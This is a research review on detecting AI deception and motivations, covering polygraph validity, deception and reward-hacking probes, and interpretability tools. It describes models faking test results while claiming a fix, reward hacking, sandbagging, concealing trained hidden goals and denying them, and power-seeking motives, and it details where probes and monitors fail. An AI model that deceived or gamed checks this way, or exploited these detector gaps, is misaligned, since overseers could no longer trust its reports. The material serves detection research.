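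They based their estimates on 57 studies, and complained that most of the relevant research fell below the standard that US science agencies normally require for funding. Fifty-two sets of laboratory data, covering 3,099 examinations, had a median accuracy index of 0.86. The index is the chance that a random liar produces a more suspicious chart than a random honest person, so guessing would score 0.5. The percentage of people the test judges correctly is a different figure, which depends on the examiner's threshold and on how many of the people tested are lying. At thresholds where about 10% of honest people failed, the share of liars caught ranged from 43% to 100% across studies.

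Seven sets of data from real investigations had a median of 0.89, but the National Research Council thought both figures were probably too high. In the laboratory, students and military trainees typically lied about mock crimes, with little at stake. In the field, researchers often relied on confessions to establish who had lied, and the test could influence who confessed. Suppose investigators press everyone who fails the test until some confess. Each confession then counts as a success for the polygraph, while a guilty person who passes may never be pressed and so may never enter the data.

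Screening employees is harder still, because very few of them are spies. The reviewers imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than the evidence supports. If the threshold is low enough to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. In the odds formula, a failed test therefore has a likelihood ratio of:

**(8 ÷ 10) ÷ (1,598 ÷ 9,990) ≈ 5**

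Only about 1 in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. With a stricter threshold, only 39 loyal employees would fail, but 8 of the 10 spies would pass. Real spies could also train to beat the test, since people can deliberately alter everything a polygraph records.

Screening questions are also vague. An employee asked if they have ever revealed classified information may not know whether a half-remembered conversation counts, and so may feel deceptive while answering truthfully. When agencies screen job applicants, they also have to infer what someone will do from what that person has done, and lying about past drug use may not predict spying. An instrument for AI motivations would have to support the same kind of inference.

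Later reviews have not settled the argument. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) found that the quality of research had changed little in 15 years and that the 2003 conclusions still stood. It also accused the test's defenders of misrepresenting the 2003 review. Honts, Thurber and Handler pooled 138 datasets in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test* and concluded that the test can be accurate. One of the three worked for Converus, which sells lie-detection tests. The speaker in *The Polygraph*, a talk at the British security research centre CREST, recalls a prominent critic leaving a lobby because Charles Honts was there.

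The speaker thinks accuracy depends entirely on the type of test. One alternative, the concealed information test, measures reactions to a detail that only the culprit should know, such as which file was stolen. Its median index in the 2003 review was slightly higher (0.88 against 0.85), though the difference could have been due to chance. It also has a narrower target, because recognising a detail is a more definite state than being deceptive. But an innocent person who heard about the theft from a colleague would also recognise the file.

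### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the general problem long ago. Nobody can check an anxiety questionnaire against anxiety itself, the way an employer can check a typing test by watching people type. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed judging such a test by the predictions it supports. A theory of anxiety might predict that scores rise before an exam, fall after a sedative and agree roughly with what friends report. Each prediction could fail, and together they form what they called a nomological network. Cronbach and Meehl gave more weight to successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour than to many about similar ones.

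A failed prediction is harder to interpret. The test may not measure anxiety, the theory of anxiety may be wrong, or the experiment may have been a poor one. Weber's critics faced much the same choice when they found no gravitational waves with their own detectors. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed the 1955 advice, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

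The polygraph's weakness looks like a case of this. Researchers had many correlations between charts and lies. But according to the National Research Council, they had not developed and tested theories of what produces the reactions on the charts, which made it hard to say whether results from one setting would carry over to another.

AI researchers have some advantages over psychologists. Carlsmith points out that they can put the same model through a huge number of situations, change one detail at a time, and repeat the tests after each round of training. People presumably arrived at concepts such as integrity and narcissism through a much less systematic version of this process. But an AI that is trying to mislead its examiners is an unusual subject for science. Polygraphs have trouble with trained liars, which may be a mild version of the same problem. Carlsmith warns that if developers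 train a model until their detector no longer finds anything, they may only teach the model to hide better. The risk is lower if they keep the detector out of training and use it only to check the result.

### Four things a tool might detect

Tools that read a model's activations could pick up several different states, and it is easy to mistake one for another:

- A **false statement** is one that conflicts with information the model has. Researchers can produce known cases by instructing a model to say something untrue.
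- A **belief about being tested** is an internal representation that the situation is a test, whether or not the model mentions it.
- A **plan in the current task** is what the model is trying to do now, such as deleting a log file. Researchers can often check it against what the model does next.
- A **lasting aim** is something that explains the model's choices across many different situations. No single output can confirm it.

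*From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* similarly distinguishes intentions, which are a model's local objectives in one episode, from the motivational structure that produces them. That structure includes priorities, meaning which drives take precedence when they conflict.

Suppose a developer asks a model to fix a program that fails its tests. The model writes code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, then reports that it has fixed the bug. Using a perfect set of tools, the developer finds that the report is false, that the model represents the task as a test, and that it planned to fake the result. The developer still does not know why the model faked it.

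It could have any of the three motives for cheating in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*: a high score, rewarded habits or power later. All three fit the readings, because each would lead the model to make the same plan and tell the same lie. The motives come apart only in other situations. Roughly, and assuming that the model believes what it is told:

| Motive for cheating | Nobody will score the task | Admitting failure earns full marks | It can weaken its monitoring unseen |
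|---|---|---|---|
| A high score | Does not bother to cheat | Admits it | Does so only if this raises its score |
| Rewarded habits | Cheats anyway | Probably cheats anyway | Does nothing, unless a habit happens to fit |
| Power later | Cheats only if the result might affect its release | Admits it | Does so if it expects to succeed |

An instrument for motivations would have to predict the right row from readings taken during the original task. Even a flawless lie detector might not help with this. Correct predictions for many models and many kinds of situation would build up the network that Cronbach and Meehl described.

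A harmful action does not prove that a model has a bad aim either. In simulations of frontier models from several companies in summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) distinguishes harmful compliance, in which a model follows a user's harmful request, from cases in which the model pursues its own motivations. The action could look the same in both.

Even a correct reading of a model's motivations might go out of date. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* predicts that AI motivations will change after release, particularly if models gain better memory or communicate more with one another, and suggests that a model's own reflection might shape them more than training does.

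### Motives and opportunities

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith defines an AI's motivational system as the criteria it uses to evaluate plans. An AI can have such a system without human feelings or desires, but its plans must drive what it does. Carlsmith adds that to seek power in the way people usually worry about, an AI must also stick to its plans, understand its situation, and care about outcomes far enough in the future for power to be useful.

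Even then, it has to prefer going rogue to its best alternative. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal from her company by hacking its payment system. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money, how bad it would be to get caught, how much she minds stealing, and how content she is without it, as well as her chance of success, p. As a formula, she steals if:

**p × gain + (1 − p) × loss − inhibition > satisfaction**

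Suppose the gain is 100, the loss −200 and the satisfaction 0. An employee with an inhibition of 20 steals once p exceeds 220 ÷ 300, or about 73%. One with an inhibition of 200 never steals, because p would have to exceed 400 ÷ 300, or about 133%. As long as the company's security keeps p below 73%, neither steals, and years of spotless records would not distinguish them. Their motives matter most when the security fails, because the first employee may then steal and the second still won't.

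Developers of powerful AI may face the same problem. They can keep an AI honest partly by limiting its options, and Carlsmith notes that societies do this with people, most of whom can't be trusted with unlimited power either. But an AI that could take over in many ways might find one that its inhibitions don't cover. An instrument would have to measure how strong an AI's dislike of deception is compared with whatever the AI stands to gain, and whether that dislike applies to unfamiliar methods.

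However, the reading need not cover everything about the AI. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that an AI with quite alien motivations might still reject the dangerous options, although it would be risky to count on this.

Choices that switch at a predictable point would support Carlsmith's picture. Researchers could estimate the strength of a model's inhibitions from harmless tasks, then raise the apparent chance of success in new ones and check whether the model's choice switches at the point the estimate implies. If the switch depended mostly on how they worded the task, a fixed set of criteria would describe the model poorly.

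### The Assistant and whatever produces it

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, suggests looking more specifically at the character the AI has been trained to play. A language model first learns to continue text of all kinds, which requires modelling the people and fictional characters in it. The essay proposes that later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, that users mostly interact with this character, and that its traits explain most of what the AI does.

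This accounts for some odd results. Models trained to write insecure code without being asked also began to express a wish to harm people. This did not happen when the same training examples explicitly requested insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who sabotages code unprompted is more likely to be malicious than someone who does it on request, who may just be following instructions. In one such model, researchers found an internal feature they could adjust to strengthen or weaken the bad behaviour. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

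If the account is right, an instrument would be much easier to build. A model's internal representation of its own deception should resemble its representation of human deception, and the many texts about human liars could serve as known cases. The motives to look for would also be familiar, such as ambition or resentment. Marks and colleagues admit that this evidence may be biased, because researchers may find representations learned from human text more easily than new ones created by later training.

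They are also unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the underlying network has no aims and runs the character as a computer runs a program. At the other, it is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. In between, a simple mechanism might choose which character to play, and this could deceive people without any character lying. Suppose that a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. Training the model to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics might teach it to switch to Bob whenever they come up. Bob would answer sincerely, so a tool that looks for a character's intention to deceive would find nothing.

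One experiment shows how hard these possibilities are to separate. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that offered a pleasant task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails, then let the model complete the sentence announcing the result. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the experiment, the model before its later training mostly split about evenly. The preference appeared even though the model was writing the user's words. The underlying network may have acquired its own preferences, or the Assistant's preferences may affect everything the network writes.

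A model's statements about its aims do not settle this either. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model went on to name the goal as making paperclips, a stock goal from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had given the model that goal.

Their account would gain support if measures built from text about people predicted what an AI does in situations unlike that text, and if changing one trait changed many behaviours, as a change of character would. It would count against the account if an AI steadily pursued a result that none of the available characters wants.

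### Whether there is a stable motivation to read

Perhaps a model has no single set of motives. Thermometer makers were lucky that hotness was close to one quantity, and nobody knows yet whether the same is true of a model's aims. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* cites a large study of real conversations (Huang et al., 2025) in which many of the values the AI expressed depended on context. The post also suggests that whatever organises a model's choices may be too complicated to describe in English as a list of drives and values.

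Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure part of this. They asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by acting erratically, and defined incoherence as the share of error that comes from variation between attempts:

**incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)**

If the right answer is 10 and a model always says 12, its squared error is 4 and its incoherence is 0, because all of the error is bias. If it says 8 half the time and 12 the other half, the average squared error is still 4, but the incoherence is 1. Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned for longer.

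This is weaker evidence against stable aims than it may seem. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's technical definition of incoherence is not what people ordinarily mean by the word. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the experiments do not establish the conclusion, since the main experiment sorted exam questions by how much reasoning the models used. Questions that take longer are presumably harder, and even someone who badly wants to pass an exam will give scattered answers to the hardest questions.

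Models do contradict themselves in stranger ways. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered that it does not, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues guess that the model was trying to play a character with two conflicting traits, a knowledgeable helper who also tends to say no to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions. That may be right, but an account that can explain both consistent and inconsistent behaviour needs to predict which will occur.

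A better test of the sceptical view would use choices between aims instead of exam answers. Researchers could estimate a model's priorities in one set of situations, then try to predict its choices in a very different set, including some where acting on those priorities has drawbacks. If the predictions were no better than guesses based on the wording of each prompt, even as models became more capable, an instrument would have little to read beyond the current task. Successful predictions would show that the model has something lasting to measure, though not that it has only one aim.

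## Probes trained to detect deception and cheating

A probe is a small classifier that detects a property from a model's activations. To train probes for deception, researchers use lies that they have instructed a model to tell. A probe takes very little compute to run and might catch a lie that can't be detected from the text. Showing that it detects lying itself is much harder, because many other things accompanied lying in its training examples.

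### How a linear probe works

Researchers build the simplest kind, a linear probe, in four steps:

1. They collect responses and label each one honest or deceptive.
2. They run the model on each response and record the activations at one stage of its processing, called a layer, often averaging over the whole answer. This gives a list of numbers, x. For Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model that many of these studies use, the list has 8,192 numbers.
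3. They find a list of weights, w, and an offset, b, that give deceptive responses higher scores than honest ones.
4. They score each new response as w · x + b and flag it if the score is above a threshold.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) describes two common methods for the third step. One subtracts the average honest activation from the average deceptive one. The other, logistic regression, adjusts w and b until the scores, converted to probabilities, fit the labels as well as possible.

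Suppose that x has only two numbers. Three honest responses have activations (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 3), with an average of (2, 3). Three lies have (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), with an average of (5, 2). So:

**w = (5, 2) − (2, 3) = (3, −1)**

An offset of −8 puts zero halfway between the two averages. The honest responses then score −7, −6 and −2, and the lies score 3, 4 and 8. A new response at (4, 2) scores 3 × 4 − 2 − 8 = 2, which is on the deceptive side.

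A threshold of zero separates these six examples, but it may not work well in practice. If users will tolerate a false positive rate of 1%, they can score 1,000 honest responses and set the threshold so that only ten exceed it. If that threshold is 3.5, the probe will no longer flag the lie that scored 3, and it won't flag the new response either.

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC. This is the accuracy index from the polygraph studies, on which guessing scores 0.5.

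### Apollo's deception probe

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published a much-copied deception probe in 2025. They placed each of a set of true statements about science after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, then used logistic regression to tell the two cases apart. They tested the probe on role-playing, on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly at a task), and on insider-trading scenarios in which the model deceived without being told to. The probe's AUROC for role-playing was 0.964 on Llama-3.3-70B, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026).

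Apollo set the threshold so that the probe should flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests, and reported that it then caught at least 96% of the role-playing lies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code. The probe's score for a response is an average over all its tokens (words or parts of words), but the code had set the threshold using scores for single tokens. When they corrected this, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

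The Apollo team had itself warned that the threshold was unstable and that small choices, such as which layer to read, could greatly change the detection rate. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) note in *The Geometry of Lies* that the team also found the probe could respond to scenarios related to deception.

### New kinds of lie

A probe is of limited use if it catches only the kind of lie in its training data, because nobody knows in advance how a model will lie. Al Zami and colleagues tested whether probes catch other kinds of lies using Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one dataset had an average AUROC of 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the others.

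The hardest dataset contains cases where a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. The benchmark's own probe scored 0.12 on these, so it usually gave honest answers higher scores than deceptive ones. Moustafa and colleagues found the same reversal on a different model.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on statements about five kinds of truth, including logic, ethics and fiction. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.

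The information needed to catch a new kind of lie is often present in the activations. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-playing and tested it on sandbagging, where it scored 0.606. A probe trained on sandbagging examples scored 0.869, even though it used only 100 components of the activations, derived from the role-playing data. The first probe had found a direction that worked for role-playing but not for sandbagging.

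More varied training data may help, but the evidence is mixed. Ying and colleagues recovered good performance by training a probe on all their kinds of lie together, but the probe had then seen examples of every kind in the test. Moustafa and colleagues added a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, but the full mixture was never the best training set for lies the probe had not seen.

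The best results come from a much larger project, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 types and trained several kinds of probe, including small neural networks that read many layers at once. They tested the probes on AI agents that had a legitimate task and, in some runs, also a hidden instruction to do something else. After each action they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for "yes" and "no". The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of environments, against 0.977 for the strongest AI monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. Performance was still improving when the researchers ran out of training data.

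The margin was larger at a strict threshold. With a false positive rate of 1%, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the relevant steps than a monitor using the model Kimi K3. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold using the test data, which someone deploying the probe could not do.

Lies about a model's own hidden goals are a harder test for probes, because the same denial can be true of one model and false of another. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to conceal a behaviour or a belief, such as a belief that the user is female. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Their version of Apollo's probe scored 0.85 on prompted lies but only 0.52 on these models, close to guessing. An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but the test favoured the judge because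 they had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven models from that study and one of their own, and their probes did much better, with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. Part of the difference may come from the measure, since AUROC doesn't depend on choosing a good threshold. They also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and measured the probability it gave to admitting the lie. This simpler method had a median of 0.913, against 0.908 for their most flexible probe, so reading the activations added little in this test.

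The probe did worst on a model trained to do badly at mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was working and that this model did not really believe it had the goal. As some evidence for this, the score rose to 0.93 when they put an example of the hidden behaviour into the conversation. But without an independent way to establish what the model believes, a low score could mean either a poor probe or a wrong label, the same circularity that Collins described in Weber's case.

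Wrong labels are a real possibility. Cooney and colleagues had another model check one of the datasets in Liars' Bench, and that model disagreed with the answer marked as correct in 34% of the cases labelled as lies.

### Larger models

Probes mostly work better on larger models. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found that probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion weights, reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on versions trained to reason. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors, including two probes, on 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion weights. All four did better on more capable models, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

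Researchers may even be able to forecast this. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted curves to results from small models and recorded a prediction for each larger model before measuring it. But Cooney and colleagues' trend comes entirely from models that had been told to lie, and their results on models trained to lie give little reason to assume that the trend holds for those models.

### What else a probe might be detecting

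In Apollo's training data, the deceptive examples all follow an instruction to be dishonest. A probe could therefore fit the labels perfectly by detecting the instruction, whether or not the model goes on to lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a direct test in which a model received honest or deceptive instructions, followed by inserted responses that stated nothing and so could not be lies. The probes still distinguished the two kinds of instruction.

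The usual remedy is matched pairs, examples that differ only in whether the answer is a lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to test eight earlier probes. Models played 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and an astronomer who follows Ptolemy. Asked whether the Earth travels around the Sun, the model answers no as the astronomer and yes as the ordinary assistant. Most probes did well when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. The researchers then put both answers after the astronomer's prompt, so the prompt no longer revealed the label.

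They also tested whether the probes were detecting obedience. They asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compared the correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the requested brackets, "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Probe | Each answer with its own prompt | Both answers with the same prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's instruction-based probe | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
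| Cooney and colleagues' follow-up question ("Did you lie?") | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Probe trained on DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' own probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

DolusChat is a dataset of about 130,000 truthful and dishonest answers, arranged in pairs that share a prompt. The pairing seems to have protected the probe trained on it from the change of prompt, but in the obedience test the probe still ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. The last probe's perfect score on obedience is not surprising, because its training data included correct answers that broke instructions. Its result with the shared prompt is better evidence, because the researchers had not trained it on characters.

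Whether some of these results are failures depends on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count any answer that contradicts what the ordinary assistant would say as a lie. Someone who thinks a model playing a flat-earther isn't lying might not mind if a probe didn't flag its answer. That objection doesn't apply to the obedience results, which involve no character.

Text-only baselines measure how well a classifier can detect deception from the words alone. On the hazardous questions in Liars' Bench, checking whether a response denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916, because nearly all the lies were denials. Al Zami and colleagues built one probe from characters who pretend not to know things. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers, it caught 88% of these lies but also flagged 95% of the honest denials. The false positive rate on ordinary answers was therefore a poor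 guide to the rate on the cases in dispute, much as PCAST had warned that error rates on clear fingerprints are a poor guide to those on smudged ones.

They then compared only responses that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. Their three main probes of this type scored between 0.71 and 0.72, while the best 2.5% of randomly chosen directions scored 0.733 or more. Another probe, built by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, scored 0.793. This is more encouraging, but a text classifier could tell those two sets of questions apart 95% of the time, so topic may still have contributed to the score.

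Shuffling the labels is a weaker control because it cannot distinguish a probe that detects lying from one that detects only the topic. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) randomly reassigned the training labels, retrained its probes and tested them on the correct labels. If a probe still did well, something would be wrong with the procedure. But shuffling also breaks any link between the labels and the topic, so both kinds of probe would do badly after it.

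### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task by exploiting how it is scored, for example by copying an answer key. It is a more convenient target for probes than lying is, because researchers can often find the cheating in the model's output.

*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that develops tools for examining AI models, covers three of the most capable open models: Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. The researchers found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts on three common benchmarks for AI agents. They used simple artificial code examples to find a direction in the activations, subtracting one average from another as in the example above. They report that their probes generalized well beyond their training data and caught cheating that AI monitors missed when reading the models' written reasoning.

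To show that the direction represented a real concept, the researchers looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage described computers designed to be fast only during speed tests, and another described a program that hid information in an image so it could cheat. These examples make it unlikely that the probe detects some quirk of the code examples. But the model was not cheating when it read these passages, so the probe might also flag an honest model that is discussing or fixing a loophole.

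The behaviour Goodfire describes includes recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, as well as copying solutions from memory. A probe for all of these might partly detect that a model thinks it is being tested.

False alarms are a smaller problem when cheating is common. If half of all attempts involve cheating, a probe that catches only 50% of them, with a 5% false positive rate, would still be right about 91% of the attempts it flagged. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes probes with a threshold set to give a 5% false positive rate on separate validation data, so the rate might be different on the tasks themselves.

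*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) also reports that probes made by subtracting averages detect reward hacking easily. But an activation recorded while a model cheats may reflect only the text of the cheat. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) avoids this problem by reading the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes its answer.

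A good probe can also be unnecessary if checking the model's text works just as well. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* tested probes on a model with half a billion weights, trained on arithmetic problems that had a loophole in the scoring. The probes detected the cheating almost perfectly, but so did simple checks such as searching the output for particular strings. The model had learned only obvious cheats, so the result is weak evidence about subtle ones.

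### Categories that nobody labelled

A probe's score measures only the distinction used to label its training examples. In the two-number example, the average honest activation is (2, 3), which scores −5. An activation of (12, 33) is far from every training example, honest or deceptive, but it also scores −5. The model could be doing something that nobody had thought to label, and the probe would give it the same score as an ordinary honest response.

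Even within deception, training labels leave some cases out. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) divides deception into 16 types. A probe trained for a particular type beat a general one on 12 of the 16, but someone had to identify the type first. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on statements that a model believes are false, and say they do not aim to detect statements that are misleading but true.

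Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model themselves. It steered paying customers towards a fictional company and denied doing so, but behaved normally with free users. Their probe caught 94% of the false denials to paying customers, at a false positive rate of 2%. The model also denied having this goal when free users asked about it, and the probe flagged only 2% of those denials. The researchers suggest that in those conversations the model played a character that did not believe it had the goal. If so, the probe correctly found no lie, but an auditor with only a free account would have learned nothing about what the model did to paying customers.

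## Tools that turn activations into features or sentences

To train a probe, researchers must decide what they are looking for and collect labelled examples of it. Three other kinds of tool can find something without labelled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into components, an activation oracle answers questions about it, and a natural language autoencoder writes a description of it. These tools could reveal something nobody had thought to look for, but without labels it is harder to check whether a reading is right.

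### Sparse autoencoders

Language models seem to represent far more concepts than there are numbers in an activation. Each number therefore helps to represent many concepts, and looking at the numbers one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate the concepts. Its encoder turns an activation, x, into a long list of strengths, z, most of which are zero. Its decoder uses them to rebuild the activation as closely as it can:

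**encoder: z = f(Ex + e)**

**decoder: x′ = Dz + d**

The autoencoder learns E, e, D and d in training, and f is a simple function that, in the basic version, turns negative values into zero. Each column of D is a direction that researchers call a feature, and each number in z shows how active one feature is. Training reduces this quantity, averaged over many activations:

**loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in z)**

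The first term is the error in rebuilding the activation. The second penalizes using many features, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. Each autoencoder had 73,728 features, with roughly 80 to 320 active at a time.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has three features, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation exactly with strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two features, or with a strength of 5 on the third. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the second. The loss doesn't depend on what the model does with the activation, so the model may use either description or neither.

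The features start without names. Researchers usually collect the passages of text on which a feature is most active and ask another model what those passages have in common. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 such passages for each feature. A second copy then used the resulting description to predict which of 100 other passages would activate the feature. Half of them did, so random guessing would score 50%. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead trains a model to describe a feature from its direction alone.

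A feature's label can pass this kind of test and still be wrong. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that the test cannot distinguish what a feature does from something that only correlates with it. A feature labelled "deception" might really respond to crime fiction, and the label would predict its activity well until somebody tried it on other text.

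### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a copy of a model, trained to answer questions about the original model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) run the original model on a prompt and record its activations. They then ask the oracle a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive, and insert the activations at placeholder positions before the question. The oracle never receives the prompt itself. They train it on about a million example questions with known answers, including which words came just before or after the activations.

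The oracles were tested on models with planted secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word but never used it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. On a second test, in which a model secretly followed coded instructions, the oracles scored 59% and the best earlier white-box tool scored 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best black-box method on two of three such tests.

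Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrong, and answer confidently on little evidence because their training didn't teach them to express doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might also reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. Its answer would then be just another interpretation of the text. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about fictional people and gave them prompts containing only a name. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time when asked for a fact such as the person's favourite food, against about 5% without training. This suggests that oracles can read some information that isn't in the text, though not reliably.

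A negative answer is also weak evidence that a concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that may fail to report particular concepts even when those concepts are present in the activations.

### Natural language autoencoders

The wording of a question can suggest an answer to an oracle. When Anthropic researchers reworded the questions for their own oracles, scores moved by as much as 10% in either direction. They introduced a method in May 2026 that avoids this problem because it asks no question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and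 tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the difference between the two.

They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

**variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)**

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The versions for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

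This objective doesn't require readable English. Untrained verbalisers wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on Claude's guesses about what a model might be "thinking" as it read a passage. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting far from that style. The two copies probably did not develop a private code in which ordinary words carry hidden meanings, because the variance explained fell only slightly when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French.

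On five tests with known answers, such as a user's occupation, the descriptions became more informative during training. Some gains were small, such as the improvement from 83% to 86% on a classification test by the version for Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model given the original text would probably do well on all five, so the tests cannot show that the activations were necessary.

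Bazzani and Mossing (2026) designed a harder test in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The activations evidently held information that the model could not otherwise report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a stronger model could have found the same information without a white-box tool.

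Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the method to compare models. They subtracted an original model's activations from those of a version with a secret word, and the method's description of the difference revealed the word for most of the models they tried.

The test closest to reading a motivation was an automated audit, in which an AI auditor had to find the common cause of a model's habits. Anthropic had trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to do whatever it believed would score well with the reward model, the system that grades answers in training. Its habits included adding chocolate to recipes, and it concealed the reason. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors using such an autoencoder succeeded 12–15% of the time without seeing the training data.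 Auditors without the autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining the model's internals.

This is a real improvement, although the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The result also depended on the layer, since versions of the tool for a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the reward model. The verbaliser had also started as a copy of the audited model, so its own weights contained the secret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues defend this choice because auditors of a real model could also start from a copy, but some of what the verbaliser wrote may have come from its own weights and not from the activation it was describing.

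### Invented details

Many of the claims in the descriptions are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Claude Opus 4.6, claims about a text's general theme were right 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about a person or thing in the text and 24% for claims about specific details. One description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain it. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) lists possible causes of such errors, including the tendency of the verbaliser, which is itself a language model, to fill gaps with plausible text.

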